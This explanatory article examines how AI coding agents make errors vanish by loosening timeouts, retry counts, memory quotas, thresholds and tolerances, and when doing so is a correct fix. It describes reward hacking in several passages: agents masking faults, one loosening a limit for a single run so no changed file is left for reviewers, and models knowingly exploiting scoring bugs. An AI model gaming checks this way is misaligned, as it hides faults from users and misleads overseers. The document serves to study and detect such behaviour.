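# AI agents that make errors disappear by loosening limits, timeouts and thresholds

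## What it means to loosen a limit, and why the error disappears

A limit is any set value in a program or its tests that produces an error when crossed, such as the longest time a database query may take, the most memory a process may use, or the furthest a computed number may be from the expected one. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running tools, reading the results and acting again. When someone asks an agent to fix an error, the agent can often make it disappear by loosening the limit that triggered it. This is sometimes the correct repair, but sometimes it removes the error without fixing the underlying fault.

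Suppose an online shop has a test that loads a customer's order history. The test has a 30-second timeout, so the system stops it and reports a failure if it runs longer. A change to the database then removes an index, the structure that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. The query behind the test slows from 2 seconds to 45, and the test fails. An agent asked to fix the test changes `@pytest.mark.timeout(30)` to `@pytest.mark.timeout(120)`. The test now passes, but the query still takes 45 seconds, and customers still wait for it when they open their order history.

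The edit works because a limit reduces a continuous quantity to pass or fail. The check passes when the quantity, *q*, is at most the limit, *L*, and fails otherwise. An engineer can make a failing check pass by lowering *q*, which here means restoring the index, or by raising *L*. Raising *L* turns every failure with *q* between the old limit and the new one into a pass, but leaves *q* unchanged. Once *L* is 120 seconds, the test passes whether the query takes 2 seconds or 119, so a further slowdown from 45 seconds to 100 would produce no error.

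The limit is also usually in a different place from the fault. For example, the timeout may be in a test file while the fault is a missing index in a database. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs an agent to separate "the proximate trigger, where it blows up" from the place where the fault originates, and to predict which inputs should fail before it changes anything. An agent that stops at the error message has found only the trigger and a limit that is easy to change.

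### The kinds of limit

Several parts of a software project reduce a quantity to a verdict in the same way, including continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each code change.

| Kind | Example | Loosened | Quantity | Where this one sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | `@pytest.mark.timeout(30)` | `@pytest.mark.timeout(120)` | Seconds | A test |
| Retry count | `MAX_RETRIES = 3` | `MAX_RETRIES = 10` | Attempts | The running program |
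| Resource quota | `memory: "128Mi"` | `memory: "512Mi"` | Memory in use | The running program's configuration |
| Validation threshold | `fail_under = 80` | `fail_under = 70` | Percentage of code the tests execute | A CI check |
| Numerical tolerance | `assert_allclose(x, y, rtol=1e-7)` | `assert_allclose(x, y, rtol=1e-3)` | Distance from the expected value | A test |

The timeout in the table belongs to pytest-timeout, a *pytest plugin to abort hanging tests* (pytest is a common testing tool for Python). Running programs also have timeouts. For example, Amazon's Redshift database has a setting that stops any statement that takes longer than a given number of milliseconds. According to AWS's *statement_timeout* page, this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so even a fast query can exceed the limit when the database is busy.

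A retry count is how many times a program repeats a failed operation before it reports the failure. Sample code from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, retries a service call after certain errors while `retries < MAX_RETRIES`. The retry count limits how many attempts a success can take, so a service that fails often can look healthy if the program retries enough times.

Resource quotas are enforced less predictably. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in isolated containers, lets an operator cap a container's memory. Its guide, *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, explains that the operating system may kill a container that exceeds the cap, but only when it detects memory pressure, so a program can run over its limit for a while without any error. If the program leaks memory, raising the cap mostly delays the kill.

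A validation threshold is the value a result must reach, or stay under, for a check to accept it. The usual example is a minimum for test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Coverage.py's *Configuration reference* defines `fail_under` as a target percentage. If coverage is below that target, the command exits with status 2, which a CI system normally treats as a failed check.

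A tolerance is how far a result may differ from the expected value and still pass. In NumPy, Python's main numerical library, `assert_allclose` compares the difference between the two values with a bound built from an absolute and a relative part:

|actual − desired| ≤ atol + rtol × |desired|

By default, the absolute tolerance (atol) is 0 and the relative tolerance (rtol) is 10⁻⁷. For an expected value of 100, that permits an error of 0.00001. Replacing a single character to change rtol to 10⁻³ permits an error of 0.1, ten thousand times as large.

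Lowering a number can loosen a limit. A coverage threshold becomes easier to satisfy as it falls. Both pytest-timeout and Redshift treat a timeout of 0 as no timeout, so a change from 30 to 0 removes the limit, even though it looks like an extreme tightening. pytest-timeout also accepts its value from an environment variable or a command-line option, either of which overrides the configuration file for that run. An agent can therefore loosen the limit for a single run and report that the tests pass, leaving no altered file for a reviewer to find.

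In a test, a longer timeout changes whether the test passes and adds some waiting, but in a running program it also changes how the program behaves under stress. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, notes that a client waiting on a slow request holds memory, connections and other resources for as long as it waits. Extra retries add load to a service that may be failing because of load, so raising a retry limit can make the original fault worse, which loosening a tolerance in a test cannot do. The article calculates that three tries at each of five layers of services multiply the load on the database at the bottom by 243.

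### Masked faults and corrected limits

A loosening edit is any change that makes a limit easier to satisfy, for any reason. A masked fault, such as the slow query, is a fault that remains after a loosening edit has removed the error that revealed it. A corrected limit is a loosening edit that is right because the old value was too strict for a healthy system.

Raising the limit could also have been the right fix for the order-history test. Suppose the index is intact, and the test, which does a good deal of other work, takes 15 seconds on a developer's laptop. The team then moves its tests to rented CI machines that run three times slower, so the test takes 45 seconds and fails at its 30-second limit. An agent changes the timeout to 120 and the test passes. The numbers and the changed line are the same as in the first case, but nothing is wrong with the shop. A threefold slowdown is unremarkable.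 LINCC, an astronomy software group, warns users of its Python project template that a local machine is often two to five times faster than the ones GitHub allocates for CI, and advises them to set timeouts with that in mind. A timeout can also be too short for another harmless reason. In pytest-timeout, it covers a test's set-up and clean-up as well as the test itself, and if it is too short for all of that, the documentation first suggests making it larger.

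A reviewer would see the same thing in both cases. Agents usually deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it joins the main code. The pull request shows the lines that changed, so the reviewer sees 30 become 120. To find out whether 45 seconds is normal for this test, someone has to measure the system or know its history.

Flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same code, make it harder to tell whether loosening a limit corrects it or hides a fault. If a query takes 25 to 35 seconds depending on how busy the machine is, a test with a 30-second timeout will pass on some runs and fail on others. A longer timeout makes the test pass consistently. That corrects the limit if a healthy system normally varies this much, but it hides a fault if the query should take 2 seconds.

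Some edits correct a limit that was too tight but leave the cause of the delay in place. The Amazon Builders' Library article describes a system in which a small number of calls to another service timed out just after each deployment. The timeout was around 20 milliseconds and included the time to open a new secure connection, which took longer than that. The engineers first raised the timeout for calls that had to open a connection, knowing this was a workaround. The old value was too short for what it measured, so the edit was defensible, but customers' requests still had to wait for a step that the program could have finished earlier. The engineers later changed the program to open its connections at start-up, before any customer traffic arrived, and the timeouts stopped.

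An agent's edit may never be revisited in this way. In *How to Protect Your Coding Harness from Longer Integration Test Runs*, Phoenix describes a session with eighteen failing tests and a time budget of 120 seconds for the whole suite. The agent was about to rerun the suite with the budget set to 180 seconds on the command line, which would have let the work proceed without making the slow test any faster. The article predicts that such increases accumulate from session to session, but it supports this with an argument and one developer's anecdote, not measurements. Phoenix also grants that some tests do need more time, such as those that call a real outside service or have setup work that nobody can shorten.

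### Other ways to silence an error

Agents have cruder ways to get rid of a failure. Deleting a test removes the measurement altogether. Hard-coding an answer, so that the program returns the value the test expects without computing it, keeps the measurement and fakes the quantity. Catching an exception silently lets the program cross the limit and then discards the report. A loosening edit keeps the quantity, the measurement and the report, and moves only the line. A sufficiently bad fault will still trip the new limit: if the query slows to 130 seconds, the order-history test fails again. (A timeout of 0 is the exception, and in effect belongs with deletion.)

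A reviewer who finds that an agent has hard-coded an answer the program should compute has most of the evidence needed to judge the agent, because this is almost never a correct repair. But finding a longer timeout proves little, since lengthening a timeout is fairly often the right fix.

Existing classifications do not separate loosening edits from other edits. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) sorts the suspicious behaviour of coding agents into seven types. It puts changed timeouts and retries under "evaluation-harness tampering", together with edits to dependency versions and to the choice of which tests run. It puts weakened assertions, which would include a widened numerical tolerance, under "test-oracle tampering", together with skipped tests and rewritten expected outputs. Because loosening edits are split between two types that also cover other edits, the rate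 for either type is not a rate of loosening edits. The paper also cautions, about a change to the rules for skipping tests, that reviewers must distinguish such edits from legitimate compatibility work.

### The edit, its effect and the motive

It takes separate evidence to establish what an agent changed, how the change affected the system, and why the agent made it. An observer can find the edit in the changed files or the command log. The effect depends on *q* and on what a healthy system would produce. An observer can look for the motive, so far as the word fits a language model, in the agent's written reasoning and its behavior across many similar cases.

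All three bear on whether a loosening edit is reward hacking, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes as earning high reward without completing the intended task. During training, the reward is determined by a verifier, the program or judge that decides whether an agent's work counts as a success. For coding work, the verifier is often the project's own tests. The 120-second timeout defeats the task's purpose in the missing-index case, assuming the team wanted a usable order history, but serves it in the case of the slow CI machines. A masked fault need not involve reward hacking. If a manager tells the agent to raise the timeout so that a release can go out today, and to file a ticket about the query, the agent masks the fault but does what it was told.

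Some researchers define reward hacking by what the agent does. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts any change to the test files as reward hacking, even when the agent's solution is correct. This rule is easy to apply mechanically and suits an experiment that forbids such changes under some conditions. But it would classify a corrected timeout in a test file as a hack and miss a loosened query timeout in the program itself.

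Accounts differ most on motive. The US standards institute NIST argued in 2025 that a test's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent. That is a sensible rule for scoring, but it doesn't show what kind of failure occurred, and several kinds can produce the same line of code. For example, an agent may read "timed out after 30 seconds", assume the CI machine is slow, and raise the limit in good faith without timing the query. An engineer new to the project could easily make the same misdiagnosis.

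Other agents know the real cause of an error and don't fix it. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a researcher reports that an agent, once guided to the root cause of a bug, would often say that fixing it was a lot of work and that it would rather make the simplest fix further downstream. The account concerns a program for parsing code, not limits, but an agent with the same habit could easily lengthen a timeout instead of fixing the cause of a delay. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code while showing awareness that users did not want this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes many of this year's cases as apparently deliberate and premeditated.

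Those findings make it unsafe to assume that an agent's loosening edit is an honest mistake. They do not show that a particular edit is deliberate, since subverting a scoring program is a much less ordinary act than raising a timeout. Even an agent that cares only about passing a test, and raises the limit without looking at anything, will sometimes correct a limit that really was too low.

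## When a looser limit is the right fix and when it hides a fault

Loosening a limit lets more healthy runs pass, but also more faulty ones. How many of each depends on the values the measured quantity takes with and without the fault. For most kinds of limit, simple arithmetic shows whether loosening it is worthwhile.

### Retries

Suppose a code change introduces a defect that makes a test fail on half of its runs, independently each time. If CI accepts the change when any of four attempts passes, it rejects the change only when all four fail. The probability of that is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so the defect gets through 93.75% of the time, compared with 50% for a single run.

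*Taming Timeout Flakiness* (Berndt, Baltes and Bach, 2024) describes this rule in use at SAP, where the CI system for the HANA database reruns a failed test three times and generally accepts the change if one rerun succeeds. SAP needs the reruns because flaky failures affect, on average, 99 of every 100 test runs before a merge, and very little would merge automatically without them.

Retries work well against rare random failures. *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) describes a test that failed 17 of 500 runs (3.4%) on unchanged code. If those failures are independent, allowing two attempts cuts the false alarm rate to about 0.12%, and allowing four cuts it to about one in 750,000. The third and fourth attempts prevent few additional false alarms, but they reduce the chance of catching a defect that makes the test fail half the time from 25% to 6.25%. The number of attempts should therefore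 be no higher than the test's failure rate on correct code requires. For nine of the tests they studied, Dutta and colleagues chose reruns and calculated how many to allow from an estimated or observed failure rate.

This changes if failures are not independent. Suppose half of the CI machines lack a library that the new code needs, and the test always fails on those machines. If CI runs all four attempts on the same machine, they give the same result, and the defect gets through 50% of the time, as it would with a single run. If each attempt goes to a machine chosen at random, the figure returns to 93.75%. Retries therefore hide faults that come and go between attempts but have little effect on faults that persist.

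A failed attempt can also cause the next one to fail. An Apache bug report for Hadoop, a data-processing system, describes a call that recovers a damaged block of data. The call makes several inner calls, each with the same timeout as the outer one, so the outer call expires first. The retry then fails because the recovery is already under way or finished, and allowing more retries would not help. The report's preferred fix is to make the call safe to repeat, and its second choice is to raise the outer timeout to the sum of the inner ones. That longer timeout would be a corrected limit, and anyone who reads the code can calculate it.

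*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using the turning point test to distinguish tests whose chance of failing stays constant from tests whose results depend on some changing state. The method checks whether the measurements in a series are independent by counting how often the series reverses direction. Independent random values reverse at about two-thirds of the points, while a drifting series reverses less often.

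The failure message may also help identify a flaky failure. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) reports that flaky failures are often extremely repetitive, so a new failure that matches earlier flaky ones is probably flaky too. Matching made no errors for some tests but was useless for others. The study also warns against ignoring flaky tests altogether, since they can detect real defects.

### Thresholds

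Suppose a test trains a model and requires a minimum accuracy. Healthy code averages 0.90, and code with a particular fault averages 0.87. In both cases, accuracy is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. These invented figures show how quickly a threshold can stop catching the fault as it is loosened.

| Minimum accuracy | Healthy runs that fail | Faulty runs that fail |
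|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| 0.88 | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.86 | 0.003% | 15.9% |
| 0.85 | under 0.0001% | 2.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.88 to 0.85 eliminates a false alarm rate of only about 2%, but it also cuts the share of faulty runs the test catches from 84% to about 2%.

An agent usually has to judge from a single failure whether it is a false alarm. The probability depends on how common the fault is. If one change in 50 introduces the fault, about 43% of failures at the 0.88 threshold come from it, and an agent that lowered the threshold after every such failure would be wrong that often.

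Reducing the noise is often better than moving the threshold. The average of four independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.005. With a threshold of 0.885 on that average, the test fails 0.13% of healthy results and 99.87% of faulty ones. It takes four times as long, but it raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer faults.

Dutta and colleagues developed a formal method for making this trade-off in machine-learning tests whose bounds are too tight, where results vary because the algorithms are random. In their main example, the test requires a measure of error to stay below 0.1, but random variation sometimes pushes it higher. They ran the test 100 times and fitted a curve to the largest values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate rare events such as extreme floods. The curve's 99.9th percentile was 0.2, so they proposed that as the new bound. The estimate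 matched the results of a million further runs. They rejected 0.3, the 99.99th percentile, as too extreme, and warned that a bound of 1.0 could let the test miss real losses of accuracy.

Xia, Dutta and colleagues, in *FASER*, worked on the opposite problem of bounds that are too loose. If *X* is the measured error and θ is the bound, the test passes when *X* < θ. They choose the θ that maximizes

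α · P(*X* < θ) + (1 − α) · *f*(θ)

where P(*X* < θ) is the probability that healthy code passes, which must exceed a set minimum (0.99 in their experiments), and *f*(θ) measures how well the test detects faults. The weight α sets how much a reliable pass matters compared with detection. To estimate *f*, they make many small damaging changes to the code, keep those that noticeably shift the results without crashing the program, and calculate the average share of runs in which the test fails.

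Xia and colleagues give an example from cleverhans, a library of attacks on machine-learning models. The test requires a model's accuracy under attack to be below 0.5. In the healthy runs they sampled, it never exceeded 0.24. When they introduced a fault by replacing a minus sign with a plus, the attack weakened, but accuracy stayed below 0.5 and the test still passed. Their method moved the bound to 0.29, which raised the detection score from 76.7% to 87.8%. A bound of 0.18 would have raised the score to 95%, but about one healthy run in six would have failed.

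Xia and colleagues examined 87 tests and found 23 with bounds loose enough that tightening them improved detection by at least five percentage points. This share can't be applied to tests in general, because they excluded any test that was already flaky. They also measured only the bounds in place, not how often anyone had loosened them. The developers of one project, deepchem, explained that spurious failures from flaky tests had wasted their time and pushed them toward loose bounds. Developers accepted 14 of the 19 tighter bounds that Xia and colleagues proposed, and rejected none. In thousands of later CI runs, only two of those 14 tests failed, one because of a faulty pull request and the other after a source code change shifted its normal results. The developers adjusted the bound in the second case. Berndt and colleagues later adapted the method to test timeouts, weighing flaky failures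 against computing time.

Both methods assume that the code under test is correct, which an agent looking at a new failure doesn't know. If an agent in the accuracy example sampled the faulty code and set a threshold that 99.9% of that code's runs would pass, it would choose about 0.84. The statistics would be sound, but the test would accept the fault almost every time. The samples have to come from a version that someone has other reasons to trust.

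Randomness alone does not justify a looser limit. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) examined statistical-model tests that could in theory pass or fail at random and found that most were not flaky in practice.

### Memory

The quantity in a threshold example varies around a fixed average, but memory use in a leaking program keeps growing. If a program starts at 400 MB and leaks 10 MB an hour, it reaches a 1,000 MB limit after 60 hours. Raising the limit to 2,000 MB delays this to 160 hours.

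Routine restarts can prevent the delayed crash entirely. If the team releases a new version at least every 96 hours, and each release restarts the program, memory use never exceeds 1,360 MB. The program sometimes crashes between releases under the old limit but never does under the new one, so the leak no longer produces an error.

The leak can still crash the program later, at a time that seems unrelated to the edit. A holiday week with no releases would be enough. Doubled traffic would also be enough if the leak grows with it, because at 20 MB an hour the program reaches 2,000 MB after 80 hours, before the next release is due.

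A program without a leak can look the same at first. Suppose another program also grows by 10 MB an hour from 400 MB, but it is filling a cache and levels off at 1,200 MB. The 1,000 MB limit also kills this program after 60 hours, but here raising the limit to 2,000 MB is the right fix. Under the higher limit, the two memory graphs are identical until hour 80, when the cache is full and only the leaking program keeps growing. Temporarily raising the limit can therefore help diagnose the problem, provided that someone checks the graph afterwards.

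### Overload

Retries multiply across layers of services, as in the Amazon Builders' Library calculation. Three layers that each make up to four attempts can turn one user's request into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database underneath, but only if every attempt fails. When 1% of attempts fail, a layer that allows four attempts sends about 1.01 requests for each one it receives. An agent that raises a retry count and tests the change on a healthy system will therefore see almost no extra load.

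Loosening a limit is dangerous when a system is already overloaded. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes how a brief surge in demand can start a retry storm. Requests slow down, clients time out and try again, and the retries add to the congestion. If this lasts long enough, the retries alone can keep the system overloaded after demand has returned to normal. Engineers call this a metastable failure, and it lasts until something breaks the loop.

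If new calls arrive at a fraction *r* of the system's capacity, and every call makes *n* attempts that each take the full amount of work, the total load is *r* × *n*. An overload can sustain itself when *r* × *n* exceeds 1. At 60% of capacity, two attempts per call are enough, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With ten attempts, new calls only need to exceed 10% of capacity.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced such a failure in vLLM, a program that serves language models. They sent it calls at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, then returned to 60% for 12 minutes. Clients gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds and made up to four attempts per call, which could raise the 60% load to 2.4 times capacity. With retries off, service for one model recovered 480 to 540 seconds after the surge. With retries on, and the server still working on abandoned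 attempts, no call that arrived in those 12 minutes got a complete answer. The same happened with the two other models they tested.

Having the server cancel abandoned attempts didn't restore service in any run. Between 12% and 38% of the calls that arrived after the surge got an answer. Zhang and Wang had more success with a retry budget, which refuses retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts. With cancellation off, it restored service but left many calls from the surge unanswered. Connecting each retry to the work already in progress for the same call got every call answered, though some answers came late. Both remedies limit the extra work that retries create, whereas a higher retry count would have increased it.

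Longer timeouts can help or hurt. In this experiment, the surge left about 182 seconds of work waiting. The clients' timeout was 120 seconds, so they abandoned calls that the server would eventually have reached. Zhang and Wang did not test a 240-second timeout, but it would probably have outlasted the backlog. With a long enough surge, clients would have abandoned calls at that limit too.

Once a service has stalled, a longer timeout mostly lets more requests pile up. If 100 requests arrive each second and none finishes, a 2-second timeout leaves at most 200 waiting, while a 60-second timeout leaves up to 6,000. That many waiting requests may exhaust the calling program's connection pool, so that requests unrelated to the stalled service fail too. *TFix+* (He, Dai and Gu, 2021), a study of timeout bugs in large data systems, describes an extreme case in which someone had set a client's timeout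 for the HBase database to the largest number the field could hold. When the server failed, the client hung for about 24 days.

Metastable failures are uncommon but can be severe. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 likely cases at companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of them, including an IBM outage of over three days. Engineers had to shed load, for example by dropping requests, to recover from more than half. Because companies publish reports mainly on serious outages, these figures don't show how often retries cause trouble. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, emphasizes that the usual protective mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures.

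"Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems" (Bronson et al., 2021), which introduced the term, argues that the root cause of a metastable failure is the loop that sustains it rather than the event that triggers it. Brooker (2021) agrees, because fixing only the trigger leaves the system open to the next one. By that standard, an agent that responds to timeouts in an overloaded system by adding retries strengthens the root cause.

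### A timeout that was too short

Engineers had good reason to loosen a limit in HDFS, the Hadoop file system. HDFS spreads files over many machines and keeps its directory of them on one machine, the NameNode. A second machine regularly merges recent changes into a new copy of that directory, called the image, and the two machines send the image to each other over the network.

At first this transfer had no timeout. If the NameNode crashed partway through, the second machine could wait forever, according to HDFS-1490, the Apache request for a timeout. The operators' scripts only restarted programs that had stopped, so they didn't restart the waiting program, which was still running. Developers added a timeout with a default of 60 seconds.

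That value was too short for large images. A later Apache report, HDFS-4301, noted that the timeout seemed to cover the entire transfer, so an image of several gigabytes, or one sent over a heavily throttled connection, would probably fail repeatedly. An operator posting as BOMmuraj on a support forum had this problem when the image reached 2.1 GB. The copies on the two machines had the same checksum, which indicates that the data had arrived intact, and the operator could download the file separately. Raising the timeout fixed the problem. In Apache's *Small image transfer related cleanups*, a developer also concluded that one minute was too short.

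Jingzhu He and colleagues reproduced the bug and found that the transfer took 119.64 seconds under their workload, almost twice the limit. Their system, TFix+, recommended a timeout of 138.68 seconds, and the transfer then succeeded.

To reach such a value, TFix+ first works out whether the timeout is too long or too short. If it is too long, a function runs for much longer than usual. If it is too short, the program keeps retrying, so it calls the function unusually often, and each call lasts almost exactly as long as the limit. The image transfer made repeated calls of about 60 seconds, which fits a timeout that is too short.

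TFix+ then uses records of normal runs to model how the function's duration depends on its workload and environment. For the image transfer, the inputs were the size of the image and the traffic on the network. The model estimates a duration *T*ᵣ for current conditions, and TFix+ adds a margin:

timeout = *T*ᵣ × (1 + 2*e*)

Here *e* is the largest relative error the model made on past runs. In an invented example, if the model predicts 120 seconds and its largest past error was 8%, the timeout is 120 × 1.16, or about 139 seconds. The published formula calculates *e* from overestimates, although the margin is meant to protect against underestimates. Using the largest error in either direction seems safer. Finally, TFix+ reruns the workload that caused the failure and runs the project's tests.

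This procedure would also distinguish the two order-history cases. Records from before the database lost its index don't justify a timeout of 120 seconds. If the CI machines are just slow, a model that includes machine speed predicts about 45 seconds, so the longer timeout is right. But records collected after the index disappeared would make 45 seconds look normal in both cases.

In a study of timeout bugs, He and colleagues reproduced 16 and fixed 15. In the other, Flume-1819, the new timeout ended an infinite loop, but the program also needed to save data it was holding in memory. They also examined 91 timeout bugs by hand and judged that their method would completely fix 72 and partly fix another 12. All 91 involved a misused or missing timeout, so the study can't show how often a timeout error points to some other fault. Of the 11 reproduced bugs in which a timeout had the wrong value,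 seven had one that was too long and four had one that was too short, so a longer timeout is not always the right fix.

The HDFS developers eventually found a better fix than raising the limit. According to He et al., the patch kept the 60-second default but divided the image into chunks and applied the limit to each chunk. Apache's records link the bug to a redesign of the transfer. Cloudera explains that in the old design, one machine sent a request to the other, which sent a request back to fetch the image. The first request probably received no data until the second had finished, which would explain why a limit on waiting for data acted as a limit on the whole transfer. Apache's *Checkpointing should use HTTP POST or PUT instead of GET-GET* proposed sending the file directly. Apache's later report, *Docs around dfs.image.transfer.timeout are misleading*, confirms that the setting now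 limits only how long a machine waits without receiving any data, though many users still believed that it covered the whole transfer.

A limit on how long the sender can go silent detects a dead machine equally well whatever the image's size. A 139-second limit on the whole transfer would eventually become too short, because the image grows with the file system. Raising the timeout was still reasonable for an operator whose transfers were failing that day.

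Even here, the longer timeout could hide a separate fault in the same transfer code, which the developer Todd Lipcon reported in Apache's *TransferFsImage.downloadEditsToStorage should use a tmp file for destination*. If a download of recent changes failed partway, it left an incomplete file that the program could not distinguish from a good one. Later merges then failed because the program treated the file as already downloaded and never fetched it again. A longer timeout would make interrupted downloads less common, but any other interruption could still leave a broken file, so the code needed fixing as well as the limit.

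### Questions to ask about a loosening edit

**What does the limit protect?** The history of the line that sets it often shows this. The image-transfer timeout existed to stop one machine from waiting forever for another, and 139 seconds does that nearly as well as 60. The accuracy threshold existed to distinguish 0.90 from 0.87, and a threshold of 0.85 lets both pass. Some limits protect other programs, as a retry count protects the service that receives the requests. In those cases, someone has to check the load on the protected program as well as whether the failing one now works.

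**Is the measured quantity stable or growing?** An agent needs several measurements to tell. To check for a leak, it needs readings over time, preferably beyond the point where the old limit stopped the program. For a slow operation, it can time the operation on inputs of several sizes. If the quantity grows because the workload does, a larger fixed limit will only work for a while, and it may be better to scale the limit with the workload or measure something else.

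The most useful way to check whether a healthy system would cross the limit is to run the last version known to be good on the same machine with the same load. In the order-history example, the old version takes 2 seconds if a missing index is causing the delay and 45 seconds if the machine is slow. That comparison takes about a minute. When no trusted version exists, as with a new test, the agent has to estimate what the work should require, and its conclusion should be more tentative.

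A looser limit can hide a fault unless something else still reveals it. A team that allows retries can still record how often the first attempt fails. If a defect makes half of first attempts fail, there is only a 0.1% chance that ten runs will show no first-attempt failures. A team that raises a memory limit can set an alert for steady growth, and a team that lengthens a timeout can keep a warning at the old value without stopping the work. If nothing else would reveal a fault, an agent should rule one out before loosening the limit, or tell the reviewer that it hasn't.

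## How human engineers use longer timeouts, and what happened to the failures

Engineers were lengthening timeouts long before agents did, and several research groups have counted how often. Their counts show what people do when they face the same failures as agents. Agents may have learned to lengthen timeouts from people, because language models learn to program largely from public code, which includes many commits (saved changes) that make a flaky test pass by giving it more time. None of the studies described here tests this hypothesis.

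### Waiting for a time or for a condition

Most of this research concerns tests that make asynchronous calls. Such a call returns before its work is done, so the test has to wait for the result. If it doesn't wait properly, it passes or fails depending on how quickly the work finishes. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examined 201 commits that appeared to fix flaky tests in 51 Apache Software Foundation projects. It identified the cause in 161 of them. The most common cause, found in 74, was a missing or inadequate wait.

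The simplest repair is a sleep, which pauses the test for a fixed time. The sleep acts as a limit, because the test fails if the work takes longer. One test for the HBase database slept for 2 seconds while a server started, then checked that the server was online, and failed when the server was slow to respond. The developers could have lengthened the sleep, but they replaced it with a call that waits until the server responds, and gave the whole test a 180-second timeout in case the server never does. The new limit is 90 times the old one, but the test can continue as soon as the server is ready, and the developers no longer have to guess how long that takes.

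Of the 74 fixes, 42 (57%) added or changed a wait for a condition, as the HBase developers did. (The paper's summary gives 54%, but its detailed count comes to 57%.) Another 20 fixes (27%) used a sleep, with about 12 lengthening an existing one and 8 adding one. Luo and colleagues judged that all 20 sleeps only made the failure less likely, while 23 of the 42 condition waits removed the flakiness completely. The other 19 condition waits could still fail because they had a time limit. These limits averaged 13 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for sleeps. Developers could set them high because a condition wait ends as soon as the condition is met.

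Pei, Sohn and colleagues later wrote, in *Non-Flaky and Nearly-Optimal Time-based Treatment of Asynchronous Wait Web Tests* (2024), that Luo and colleagues had found that 39 of the 74 fixes adjusted a wait time or timeout. The same figure appears in the 2023 version, *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing*. But Luo and colleagues don't report that number. It may be the sum of the 20 sleeps and the roughly 19 condition waits that had a time limit. If so, it combines two repairs with quite different results, and not all 39 were cases of a developer simply waiting longer.

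### How often engineers choose a longer wait

*A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* (Lam, Muşlu and colleagues, 2020) covers six Microsoft projects whose CI system reruns each failed test and records it as flaky if the rerun passes. Of the 87 fixes that involved asynchronous calls, 21 increased a wait or timeout. The paper reports this as 31% because it counts only the 67 fixes that the researchers could classify; it is 24% of all 87. This was the most common type of fix, although Microsoft does not encourage it. Another 19 fixes added or improved a callback, through which the program signals to the test that the work is done, and 17 removed code related to the failure.

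The share was much higher among the web tests. Pei and colleagues collected 49 flaky tests from 26 JavaScript projects and found that developers had added or lengthened a wait in 31 of them (63%). These included all 13 tests that had failed because a fixed wait was too short. The researchers found that the other 18 had failed because the test looked for a page element before the browser finished drawing it. In another 18 tests with that cause, developers made the test wait for the element itself.

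Many of the repairs to the 18 tests with a cause elsewhere were probably reasonable. In the paper's example, the developer raised the default time limit on a condition wait, in which the test searches the page for the words "Search results". The running times also suggest that the repairs were reasonable. When the researchers shortened the waits for 16 of these tests by 49% on average, the tests ran only 1.3% faster, presumably because most searches ended as soon as the element appeared. By comparison, a 33% cut in waiting made the 13 tests with fixed waits 26% faster.

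The 63% should not be applied to flaky tests in general because of how Pei and colleagues chose their sample. They searched for commits containing words such as "wait", "timeout" and "delay", which favors fixes that change a wait. They also excluded commits that changed only the program, and kept only tests whose flakiness they could reproduce in 100 runs.

At Mozilla, the choice of fix depended on the kind of failure. For *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), Eck, Palomba and colleagues asked 21 Mozilla developers to classify 200 flaky tests that they had fixed themselves. In the 52 cases of inadequate waiting, 86% of the fixes added a wait for the required event. In the 18 cases where a single test exceeded its timeout, 85% of the fixes raised the timeout. These tests had typically grown over the years while their limits stayed the same. The developers rated the effort of these fixes as high,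 at 4 out of 5, saying the right value was unexpectedly hard to find. In four other cases the whole test suite ran out of time, and the developers made the suite faster or split it up instead of raising the limit.

Eck and colleagues also identified 40 cases in which a test accepted too narrow a range of results. Developers corrected the assertion, the line that checks the result against what the test expects, in 45% of these cases. In another 20% they made the test's values less extreme or allowed a larger difference from the expected result, and in 16% they disabled the test. The published categories don't show how many of these fixes widened a tolerance, though it was probably a large share. Developers rated this the easiest kind of flakiness to fix, at 1 out of 5. That is a little worrying, because a test with a looser threshold can quickly stop catching faults.

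The Mozilla developers attributed all these timeout and range failures to the test rather than the program. If they were right, each looser limit corrected one that had been too strict. They knew the code well, with a median of seven and a half years at Mozilla, but the study did not independently check their judgment.

### Rerunning tests that developers had fixed

Lam and colleagues checked some fixes by randomly picking five of the 21 Microsoft tests with longer waits and running each one 100 times at each of five settings. They used a tool they call the Flakiness and Time Balancer (FaTB).

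FaTB starts from the developer's new value and searches for a shorter one that works just as well. Suppose a developer raised a wait from 500 milliseconds to 1,000. FaTB first tries 750, halfway between the two. If the test passes all 100 runs, FaTB halves the wait to 375. If any run fails, it tries 875. It then reports the failure rate and average running time at each setting, so that developers can choose between them.

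| Test | Wait before the fix | Wait after the fix | Shortest wait tried | Failures in 100 runs at the shortest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 206 | 82 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
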